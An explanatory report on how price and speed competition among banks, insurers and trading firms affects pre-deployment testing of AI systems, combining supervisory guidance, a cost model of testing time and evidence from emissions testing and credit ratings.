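# How cost competition affects pre-deployment testing of AI in banking, insurance and trading

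## How financial firms test AI before they use it

Banks, insurers and trading firms use AI to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud, price policies, answer customers and place orders in markets. Many of these systems are statistical models of a kind that banks have run for decades. Newer ones include generative AI (systems such as large language models that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions with limited human direction. Pre-deployment testing is the set of checks a firm runs to see whether a system works before it affects real customers, positions or claims. This testing costs money and delays the launch, so a firm that competes on price and speed has a motive to do less of it. It is hard to judge whether firms act on that motive without knowing what the testing consists of and who has the power to require it.

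A deploying firm is one that uses an AI system in its own business, whether or not it built the system. The developer of a language model has the code, the training data and its own test results, but does not know which customers a particular bank lends to or what the bank will let the model do. The bank knows both, and it bears the loss when a decision goes wrong, but it often cannot examine the inner workings of the product it has bought.

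US and UK supervisors hold banks responsible for the models they get from vendors. For fifteen years the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The two agencies expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can still vary the inputs and watch the outputs, or compare the results with those of another model. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, takes a similar position. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), a bank's board stays responsible for model risk after the bank outsources the model.

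### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Examples include credit scores and formulas that value derivatives. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. A model may contain a mistake, anywhere from the choice of data to the computer code. A bank may also misuse a sound model, for instance by using a model of car-loan defaults to set credit card limits.

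Model risk management is the rules and staff a firm uses to list, test, approve and monitor the models it relies on. In 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published guidance that dealt mainly with validation, the testing of a model by people who did not build it and do not profit from its approval. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of its covering letter, also covered how banks develop and use models and who governs them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. The three agencies replaced it in April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

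Neither regime covers the whole financial sector. SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models, and it excludes insurers and credit unions. SR 11-7 applied to banks supervised by the two agencies, so it covered trading desks inside those banks but not independent trading firms. Insurers and independent trading firms also test their models, but under other rules and often with different names for the steps.

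### One credit model from proposal to launch

Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model to decide on applications for personal loans. Its current scorecard adds up points for income, existing debt and payment history. The new model combines several hundred decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and can pick up patterns that a points system misses. The lending business proposes the model, and someone from that business becomes the model owner, who is responsible for its development, use and performance. The owner starts by writing a statement of the model's purpose, which should be narrow, such as estimating the probability that an applicant for an unsecured loan of up to £25,000 will fall three months behind within a year of borrowing.

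The owner then enters the model in the bank's inventory, which covers models in development, in use and retired. The entry names the people responsible, the product, any restrictions on use and the validation dates. The Prudential Regulation Authority also wants it to include the model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data that the developers used to fit it. If unemployment stayed between 4% and 6% in that data, using the model when unemployment is 9% means extrapolating. A system left out of the inventory is likely to miss all the later tests.

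The bank next sorts its models into tiers by importance, so that the most important get the most testing. Under the UK's SS1/23, firms rate each model's materiality (the money or number of customers at stake, and the weight of the decision) and its complexity, which rises with unusual data and with workings that are hard to explain. A tree model that decides on most of the bank's personal loans rates high on both. The 2011 US text called for rigour in proportion to materiality but set no tiers. The tier determines how thorough the validation is and how often the bank repeats it, so a model owner in a hurry would prefer a low one. SS1/23 limits the owner's ability to choose the rating by having validators reassess it independently.

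Developers check the data for errors and gaps before they check the model. They also check whether past borrowers resemble future applicants. The match is never exact, because the bank knows only whether the applicants it accepted repaid. If the bank rejected most self-employed applicants under its old scorecard, it has little evidence of whether they would have repaid. The developers can buy outside data or estimate the missing outcomes. Either way, they should document what they did, and under SS1/23 the extra uncertainty counts towards the model's tier.

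Firms then test the model on held-out data, which are records they set aside and did not use to fit it. A flexible model can match the quirks of its training data so closely that good results on that data prove little. In a stricter test, developers hold back the most recent period, because the model will be used on future cases. A common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model with a high AUC can still predict the wrong level of risk. For example, if it puts the average default risk of 10,000 borrowers at 2%, the bank should expect 200 defaults. If 300 borrowers default, the bank has charged too little for its loans, even if the model ranked the borrowers perfectly.

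Held-out data still come from the past. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that good results on them are no substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes over a period outside the development data. That comparison takes a year or more for the loans that the new model itself approves, so the agencies called for additional early-warning measures starting shortly after launch. Even a patient bank therefore launches a credit model before its most informative test is complete.

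To test stability, developers change one input slightly and see how much the output changes. A 1% rise in stated income, for example, should not cut the estimated default risk from 9% to 3%. They then change several inputs at once, because a tree model may react to a combination in ways that no single change reveals. In stress tests, they use extreme input values or the conditions of a deep recession to find where the model stops working, so that the bank can forbid its use in those conditions.

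The developers also run a simpler model on the same applicants. It might be a logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each input a fixed weight. British supervisors call this a challenger model. If the tree model's AUC is 0.79 and the regression's is 0.78, the bank has to decide whether the gain justifies using a system that its loan officers cannot explain. Close agreement between the two models is some evidence in favour of the new one, but both may rest on the same flawed data.

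The people testing the model so far have mostly wanted it to succeed. Validators now review the design, data, code and test results, and run their own tests. They may find, for example, that the model does badly with applicants who have less than two years of credit history. In a British bank, the validators make a recommendation, and a committee or a senior officer with approval authority decides.

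The decision is often to approve a model with conditions. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies in a model was to keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. The committee might approve the loan model for amounts up to £10,000 and send applicants with short credit histories to a human underwriter. Control staff could also grant a temporary exception that let a model run before validation was complete, with limits on its use and a deadline for finishing the validation. A bank under time pressure is likely to use that exception first, and it then matters a lot whether anyone enforces the deadline.

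After launch, the bank compares actual defaults with the model's forecasts. It also tracks how often loan officers override the model's answer, because a high rate suggests that the model needs rebuilding. The 2011 US text called for a review of every model at least once a year, while under SS1/23 the interval depends on the model's tier. Under both, a material change to the model means more testing.

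### Effective challenge, and who can stop a launch

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of launches lacks the right incentives. Someone who has never worked with tree models lacks the competence to question one. A validator who reports a serious flaw to a manager whom the head of lending can overrule lacks the influence to get it fixed.

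The agencies favoured separation between developers and validators, and pay that depends on the quality of the validation. But they proposed to judge independence by actions and outcomes. A bank could show that its validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their work. This standard is demanding, and it is useful to outsiders because validators can start to challenge models less while the organisation chart stays the same.

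They put less trust in challenges from a model's users, who object when the model hurts their results but tend to stay quiet when it helps them. For example, a lending team whose new model approves more loans at apparently low risk has little motive to ask why.

Several groups in a firm can stop a launch. The business line that owns the model can drop its own proposal, and it must make sure the model has been validated and approved. The independent risk function has the main power to stop a launch, since its staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check whether validations happened on time, whether the model inventory is complete and whether validators have the standing to object. They do not approve models, but they report to the board, which can order changes. They can expose a pattern of rushed approvals but will rarely catch a single one before launch.

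Most of this also appears in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identification and tiering, governance, development and use, independent validation, and remedies for models that underperform. One difference that matters for AI is that the Authority counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, whereas the US agencies required a quantitative output. A system that writes a credit memo therefore fits the British definition more easily. Under the US definition, it was probably a "qualitative approach", for which the agencies asked only for a rigorous control process. British banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and they must test models that recalibrate themselves when the cumulative changes become material.

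The British regime is weaker in some places. Banks assess their own compliance every year and do not routinely send the result to the supervisor. In *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, the Prudential Regulation Authority added that its expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal capital models. The US and UK texts show what supervisors wanted, so evidence of what banks did has to come from inspections and failures.

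### Why generative and agentic systems are harder to test

A customer-service chatbot is harder to test than a credit model. A credit model produces one number, which testers can later compare with whether the borrower repaid. Customers can ask a chatbot anything, and it replies in paragraphs. Several different answers may be acceptable, and the answer to the same question can change from one day to the next. Testers have to write questions, collect the answers, and either pay people to grade them or use another model and check its grading. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats outputs that are hard to anticipate and results that are hard to repeat as signs of higher model risk.

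Rare failures make testing expensive because testers must grade many conversations to show that the error rate is low. Suppose they grade *n* conversations, drawn at random from realistic use, and find no serious errors. The highest error rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 conversations without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 serious errors a month at a bank with a million conversations a month. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 conversations without a serious error.

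Banks test a model for a particular use, but one language model can have dozens of uses. The same product may summarise complaints in one department and help an underwriter read company accounts in another. Under SR 11-7, banks were to list any variation that needed its own validation as a separate inventory entry. That works for a handful of variants, but less well when any employee can create a new use by typing a new instruction. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), a feature in the trade publication Risk.net, described banks as racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose bots.

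The vendor may also update a language model behind the same interface after the bank has tested it, and the bank's test results then describe a product it no longer uses. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected vendors to update their models and expected banks to validate material changes, but a bank cannot plan to validate a change it does not know about. It helps if the contract requires notice or lets the bank stay on a fixed version for some months. Otherwise, the bank has to keep re-running its own test questions and look for shifts in the answers.

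An AI agent acts on its own output, so its errors become actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The OCC (2026) addressed this problem in a framework for its examiners, which uses "super intelligence" as the new official term for AI. The OCC suggested that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency they give it and how closely people oversee it, and give less weight to its technical sophistication. On that basis, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law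 firm Morrison Foerster.

### Competitive margin pressure and three claims about testing

Competitive pressure on margins affects AI projects in several ways. Rivals with lower costs push a firm to cut what it spends per customer, and automating calls, claims and loan decisions is an obvious way to do that. A rival that launches first may take customers who are hard to win back. Investors want a return when a firm has spent heavily on AI. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the 2026 successor to SR 11-7, lists increased competition as one reason why banks adopt new modelling methods.

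Competition raises the delay cost of testing, which is the profit or savings a firm gives up for each week that testing postpones a launch. If a claims tool will save an insurer £200,000 a week, eight weeks of validation cost £1.6 million in lost savings, plus the validators' salaries. A monopolist would lose those savings too, but a firm with competitors also loses business to them while it tests.

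Showing that testing has become weaker requires much more evidence than showing that it is weak today. If a supervisor finds banks running chatbots that nobody has validated, that is evidence of weak testing now, but it doesn't show whether the same banks tested any better five years ago.

Showing that testing has become weaker requires the same measure at two dates, and good measures are hard to find. Validation hours per model can fall because a bank has registered hundreds of trivial tools, even if it tests its important models as carefully as before. A bank can also keep the same hours and methods but test less well because its systems have become harder to test.

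The claim that competition caused a decline in testing is the hardest to prove. Testing might also decline because validators with the right skills are scarce, supervisors ask for less, or nobody yet knows how to test an AI agent properly. To separate competition from these causes, researchers need to compare firms that face strong rivals with similar firms that face weak ones, or compare the same firms before and after new rivals arrived. An internal record of managers cutting a test short to match a competitor's launch date would also be good evidence, but only for that firm.

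## Why competition can shorten testing, and when it does not

A profit-maximising firm stops testing when another week would cost more than it saves. Competition makes each week of delay more expensive. It can also change how much the firm loses when a system fails, which may lead to more testing or less.

### A model of testing time

Suppose a firm tests an AI system for *T* weeks before launch. Testing costs *c* a week in salaries and computing, and the delay cost is *m* a week. With no testing at all, the system would have a probability *p*₀ of a serious failure. Testing removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each week, at rate *k*, so after *T* weeks the probability is *p*₀·e^(−*kT*). A failure causes a total loss *L*. The firm bears a share *s* of it, and customers, insurers or the public bear the rest. The firm's expected cost is

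(*c* + *m*)*T* + *s*·*L*·*p*₀·e^(−*kT*)

The left-hand term grows by the same amount every week. The right-hand term shrinks quickly at first and then slowly, because early tests find most of the flaws. To find the cheapest *T*, set the derivative to zero:

*c* + *m* = *k*·*s*·*L*·*p*₀·e^(−*kT*)

At that point, the cost of another week equals the expected loss that the week would prevent. Solving for *T* gives

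*T*\* = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*s*·*p*₀·*L* / (*c* + *m*))

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. If *k*·*s*·*p*₀·*L* is no larger than *c* + *m*, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, so *T*\* is zero and the firm launches the system untested.

Software engineers have used a similar formula for decades. It comes from Goel and Okumoto (1981), *When to stop testing and start using software?*, and is restated in Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. Their formula has the expected number of bugs in place of *p*₀, and the extra cost of fixing a bug after release in place of the firm's loss. A developer can add the cost of late delivery to the weekly cost of testing, and if the total is high enough, the best policy is not to test. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software*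 (1990) also includes "a lost economic initiative" among the costs of testing.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any firm's records. In the baseline, *p*₀ is 0.2, *k* is 0.15, *L* is $200m and *s* is 0.5. Testing costs $0.1m a week and delay costs $0.4m a week.

| Case | Weeks of testing | Risk of serious failure at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.9 | 3.3% |
| Delay cost rises to $0.9m a week | 7.3 | 6.7% |
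| Firm bears the whole loss (*s* = 1) | 16.6 | 1.7% |
| System is harder to test (*k* = 0.05) | 13.9 | 10% |

When the delay cost rises to $0.9m a week, the total cost of a week of testing doubles from $0.5m to $1m. The firm cuts testing by 4.6 weeks, and the risk at launch doubles. It would stop testing altogether if delay cost $2.9m a week, or if, at the baseline delay cost, it expected to bear less than about $17m of the $200m loss.

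The risk that remains at launch is (*c* + *m*)/(*k*·*s*·*L*), which does not depend on *p*₀. A firm with a worse system tests it for longer and launches at the same level of risk, so long testing is poor evidence that a system is safe.

The last row of the table matters for generative and agentic AI, which are hard to test. When each week of testing removes less risk and competitors stay the same, the firm tests for two weeks longer than in the baseline but launches with three times the risk. If *k* fell further, to 0.025, the firm would not test at all, even with no change in its competitors.

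The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. A firm has to estimate *p*₀ and *k* from the tests themselves. Delay may cost little until a fixed date and a great deal after it. Firms can also launch before they finish testing. *Generalized software release and testing stop time policy* (Shrivastava and Sachdeva, 2019) notes that competition makes software firms reluctant to delay a release, and treats the release date and the end of testing as separate decisions. A bank that launches a chatbot to 1% of its customers while it continues testing has a lower delay cost, but those customers bear some of the risk.

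Banking Dive reported in February 2025 that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had warned that less regulated firms may be quicker to take risks with generative AI, which may push banks to adopt it more aggressively. Two months later, in *AI, Fintechs, and Banks*, Barr (2025) described the relationship between banks and financial technology start-ups as a race between speed and scale, in which generative AI could become "a competitive necessity". He also thought that banks were still moving cautiously. The speeches support the idea that delay costs may rise, but contain no evidence that banks had shortened their tests.

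Doubling the share *s* has the same effect on testing time as halving the delay cost, *c* + *m*. Contracts and liability rules help set *s*. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for AI agents. If such a policy makes customers pay for an agent's mistakes, the bank has less reason to look for such mistakes before launch. By contrast, the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee (2025) proposed "skin-in-the-game" requirements that would make the providers and users of AI bear an appropriate part of the risk.

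### Franchise value

A serious failure may also reduce a firm's franchise value, which is the future profit it expects to earn if it stays in business and keeps its customers. If *V* is the franchise value and *q* is the fraction of it that a serious failure destroys on average, the firm's loss is *s*·*L* + *q*·*V*. A firm with more to lose tests for longer. If a bank in the baseline example has a franchise value of $1bn and a failure would destroy a tenth of it, its expected loss from a failure doubles to $200m. It then tests for 16.6 weeks, as if it bore the whole of *L*.

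Thin margins reduce a bank's franchise value, which is the value of its expected future profits. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that can make sound loans or gamble. A successful gamble earns the bank more than sound loans, but if the gamble fails, depositors or their insurer take the losses and the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit from one period of gambling is smaller than the franchise value it would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. Stronger competition for deposits raises the interest banks pay until it takes up nearly all the return on sound loans. The franchise is then worth almost nothing, so every bank gambles.

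Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same idea to explain why US deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years and ran into major problems only in the early 1980s. Every bank was charged the same rate, so a bank could take more risk without paying more. Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced the value of a bank charter, and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct link between reforms that increased competition, falling charter values and the bank failures of the 1980s.

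Skipping a test is like gambling on bad loans, because the firm gains now but risks later profits. If competition halves the franchise value in the example to $500m, testing falls from 16.6 weeks to 14.6. If competition also raises the delay cost to $0.9m a week, testing falls to 10.0 weeks and the risk at launch rises from 1.7% to 4.4%. But Keeley and Hellmann et al. studied risky lending, which can close a bank, whereas a faulty chatbot rarely does. For many AI systems, *q* may therefore be close to zero, and franchise value would then have little effect on how long a firm tests them.

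Hellmann and colleagues also found that banks can become less careful when a regulator makes them fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. The shareholders then lose more if a gamble fails, which encourages care. But their money is expensive, so the rule also cuts the bank's future profits and lowers its franchise value. If the bank gives enough weight to future profits, the fall in franchise value has the larger effect.

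### Business taken from rivals

When a bank delays an AI tool that would save staff time, both the bank and society lose that time. When customers leave for a rival because of the delay, the rival gains roughly what the bank loses, so society mostly does not lose. Customers may still benefit from getting a better service sooner.

In the baseline example, suppose $0.1m of the weekly delay cost is lost savings and $0.3m is business that goes to a rival. The bank tests for 11.9 weeks, whereas someone who counted the whole $200m loss from a failure and ignored the movement of customers between banks would test for 22.7 weeks.

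Two identical banks can both end up worse off because of this. Suppose each bank loses $0.3m of business to the other for every week it launches later. If they launch on the same day, neither loses business. But each bank gains from launching a little sooner, whatever the other does, until both are testing for 11.9 weeks. Testing, lost savings and expected losses from failure then cost each bank $5.7m. If both tested for 18.1 weeks, these costs would be $4.9m each. An agreement to test for 18.1 weeks would be hard to keep, because a bank that went back to 11.9 weeks would take business from the other, cutting its own net cost to $3.9m and raising the other's to $6.8m.

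Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Hellmann and colleagues found a version of it in deposit markets. Even when all its rivals are prudent, a bank that plans to gamble earns a higher margin on each extra deposit, so it can profit by offering a slightly better rate to attract other banks' savers.

A supervisor can remove the gain from launching early by setting a minimum amount of testing for everyone. Federal guidance for US banks sets no such minimum for AI agents, because the banking agencies excluded agentic AI from it in 2026, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. An agreement among the banks would not fully replace a supervisor's minimum, because even if they agreed on 18.1 weeks of testing, they would be ignoring the half of the loss that falls on other people.

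A larger literature covers races between AI developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews models in which the wish to finish first leads developers to sacrifice safety, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting of the future, the harm that one firm's disaster does to others, and the contest with rivals. The testing model omits discounting but includes the other two, as the part of the loss that the firm does not bear and the $0.3m of business at stake each week. The race models probably exaggerate the pressure on firms that deploy AI, because a developer may believe that whoever finishes first will take most of the market, while a bank that launches its chatbot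 two months late usually keeps most of its customers.

### What customers can see

A bank could recover some of its delay cost if customers paid more for well-tested systems. But borrowers can compare interest rates and waiting times in a few minutes, while they have no way to find out whether validators had twelve weeks or seven. Banks therefore compete on what borrowers can see. Failures can also be hard to see, since an applicant rejected by a faulty credit model cannot easily tell that decision from a sound one. Customers who investigated would bear all the cost and share the benefit with everyone else, a problem Hellmann and colleagues mention for depositors who monitor their banks.

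When misconduct becomes public, the firm can lose far more than the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices moved when UK regulators announced penalties against financial firms. The regulators make only one public announcement per case, with full details of the penalty, making it easier to separate reputational losses from the fine. The reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines.

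Armour and colleagues studied firms that regulators had punished for misconduct, and found reputational losses only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. In a 2011 version of the study, they reported that fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices. A bank therefore has a strong reason to test a chatbot that could mislead its own customers, and a weaker one to test a trading algorithm whose errors would mostly hurt third parties. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties. Their estimate does not cover flaws that nobody noticed, because they could study only misconduct that regulators had found and punished.

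### Theories in which competition makes firms more careful

Competition may increase the fraction of franchise value that a failure destroys, because customers can move to a rival. In the earlier example, competition halved the franchise value, raised the delay cost and cut testing from 16.6 weeks to 10.0. If competition also raises the fraction destroyed from 10% to 30%, the bank tests for 13.4 weeks. The fraction would have to reach 60% for testing to return to 16.6 weeks. In this model, reputation can outweigh the delay cost only if failures are visible and customers react strongly.

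*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a situation closer to that of a firm deploying AI. Several competing firms buy access to one vendor's language model, which lowers their production costs but causes accidents, such as bad advice to customers. Each firm can pay for extra safety training to reduce these accidents. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs per customer and takes sales from its rivals, so the firms spend more on safety than they would if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit.

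But more competition can also reduce spending on safety. When more rivals enter, each firm sells less and so gains less from lowering its cost per customer. In Tsoy's formula, if the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, going from two firms to five cuts this gain by about a third, and each firm spends less on safety. As the products become more alike, spending first falls and then rises.

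In Tsoy's account, firms spend money on safety but never have to postpone a launch, which is the main reason its result differs from that of the testing model. Tsoy's account fits better when a firm can make a system safer by buying more data or hiring more testers, but the cost of delay matters more when the work takes weeks regardless of budget. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic failures. The level of safety that maximizes the industry's profits can still be too low for its customers.

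Economists also disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence and called it "mixed". They argued that earlier theories had missed forces that make banks riskier as their markets become more concentrated, including the effect of loan rates on borrowers. A bank with little competition charges higher interest, which gives borrowers more reason to take risks. Competition lowers loan rates, so borrowers choose safer projects and fewer default. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, used a model in which banks could hold riskless assets as well as loans, and again predicted that competition lowers the risk of bank failure.

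Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that lower loan rates also reduce the income from borrowers who repay, which banks need to cover losses on those who don't. In their model, more competition makes banks safer in a very concentrated market and riskier in one that is already competitive. Ferreira and Modesto (2021) also questioned the idea that competition brings stability. They found that it may hold only at loan rates too high for a market with a few competing banks, and that it depends on the assumption that a single typical borrower can represent all borrowers.

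This debate has limited relevance to testing. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism depends on how borrowers use their loans, so it has no counterpart for a chatbot or a claims tool. Even for a credit model, it affects how many borrowers default, not how carefully the bank checks the model's forecasts. A bank in a competitive market could have safer borrowers and a less well-tested model, so its loan losses would be a poor guide to its testing.

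*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes a mechanism that applies more easily to AI testing. When margins are thin, a smaller loss can make a bank fail, so the bank may choose safer loans. A firm close to failure might test an AI system more carefully for the same reason. But in the paper's model, competition makes banks less stable overall, because the direct damage from thinner margins outweighs the benefit of safer lending.

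### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best way to look for the effect of delay cost is to compare tools within a single firm. A bank's customer-facing loan app competes with rival apps, while its tool for sorting internal documents does not. If delay cost leads the bank to cut testing, it will shorten tests on the app but not on the document tool, even though the same validators and supervisors deal with both. Delay also costs the bank the savings from automation, so the comparison needs two tools that save similar amounts.

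If falling franchise value is the cause, tests should become shorter at firms whose expected profits have dropped. The cuts should be mainly in systems whose failure could threaten the firm's survival or drive away many of its customers, because that is where franchise value matters. A profitable firm facing the same rivals should cut less.

Concern for their reputation should lead firms to test hardest for failures that customers notice, such as a wrong account balance, and less for those customers cannot detect, such as an unjustified rejection. If firms do this because customers can leave, this difference in testing should grow when switching banks becomes easier.

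Firms may also test less for reasons unrelated to rivals. If AI systems have become harder to test, firms with few competitors should also launch them with more undetected flaws. A bank may test less because its vendor tests more. In Tsoy's model, firms reduce their own safety spending when the vendor increases its spending, but total safety spending does not fall. Researchers who count only the bank's hours would mistake this shift for a decline in total testing.

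For all of these comparisons, researchers need to know how many flaws remained at launch, not just how many weeks the tests took. They could estimate this by having an independent team retest the same system, as field studies of inspection quality in other markets have done with repeat checks. A new minimum testing period would offer another comparison. If banks had been cutting tests mainly to keep up with one another, those that wanted more time should support the rule and lose few customers when all of them launch later.

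## What other markets show about competition and the quality of checks

Banks rarely publish the records needed to study how competition affects AI testing, and direct causal studies in financial firms are scarce. Economists have better data on car emissions tests, corporate credit ratings, and the default estimates that banks report to their supervisors. These data cover thousands or millions of checks, and economists can compare many of them with a later default or with another bank's estimate for the same borrower.

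### Garages that test their own customers' cars

New York State leaves most vehicle emissions testing to private garages and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass. Garages earn little from the test but can earn a lot from a driver's future repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

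Researchers analysed 28 million car tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the local area and the year of the test. Each extra rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led garages to pass about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect. The researchers estimated that if no garage had had nearby rivals, cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years.

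Garages cluster in cities, so something else about cities might explain the higher pass rates. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that police departments, universities, utilities and similar bodies run for their own vehicles. These fleet garages have no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Rivals had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Garages that had opened within the past year responded to competition about four times as strongly as older ones. They had few regular customers and could not attract new ones with a lower price.

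Further evidence is that competition had a larger effect on cars that were easier to pass dishonestly. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but this also resets several self-checks, which the computer completes only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which gives a lenient garage more chances to pass a car that should fail, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

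Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. Nobody retested the cars, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Earlier studies they cite from California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most of that work covered an older tailpipe test that was easier to cheat. Even so, one more rival on the same block has a small effect compared with that much cheating. Drivers will travel much further than two blocks for a lenient garage, so the study probably understates the full effect of competition by an unknown amount.

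An outside firm that an AI vendor hires to test its product resembles an inspector paid by the party being inspected. The New York results suggest that if the vendor can switch to a more lenient tester, some testers will become more lenient. A bank's internal validators are in a different position, because the head of lending cannot take a model to another validation team.

The fleet garages are a closer match for internal validators, since they check vehicles that their own employer will keep using. With no other garages nearby, their pass rate was about four percentage points lower than that of ordinary garages, after the same controls. They may be stricter because their employer pays for any breakdown, but police cars and utility vans also get heavier use than family cars, which could explain the lower pass rate. A bank's validators can also come under pressure from a manager who wants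 to launch before a competitor does, and fleet garages in the emissions data face no comparable pressure.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Companies that issue bonds usually pay a rating agency to assess how likely they are to default. They want a high rating because it lowers their borrowing costs. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the ratings market until a third agency, Fitch, grew through mergers and new business in the late 1990s and 2000s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines whether the two older agencies changed their ratings more in industries where Fitch had gained more market share. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share of bond ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport.

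When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the average company's rating was about a fifth of a step higher, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect shrank to about a ninth of a step and was only weakly significant. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

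The higher ratings seemed to be worse at separating safe companies from risky ones; otherwise, they would have done little harm. In industries where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with an investment-grade rating. Where Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. The default results are based on fewer than 200 defaults, and the size of the effect depends on the method. With controls for company finances, the power of ratings to predict default fell by almost two-thirds between low and high competition, but in data averaged by industry and year it fell by only 14%.

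Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. As in the franchise value argument, an agency with less future profit to protect has less reason to invest in accuracy. They doubt that companies were simply shopping around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

Fitch may, however, have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found that its market share was unrelated to an industry's profits or, with one weak exception, to its borrowing. They also repeated the analysis using the share predicted from Fitch's position in 1995. The effect was again positive, but its size varied so much that they advised against relying on it. By contrast, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's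 market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

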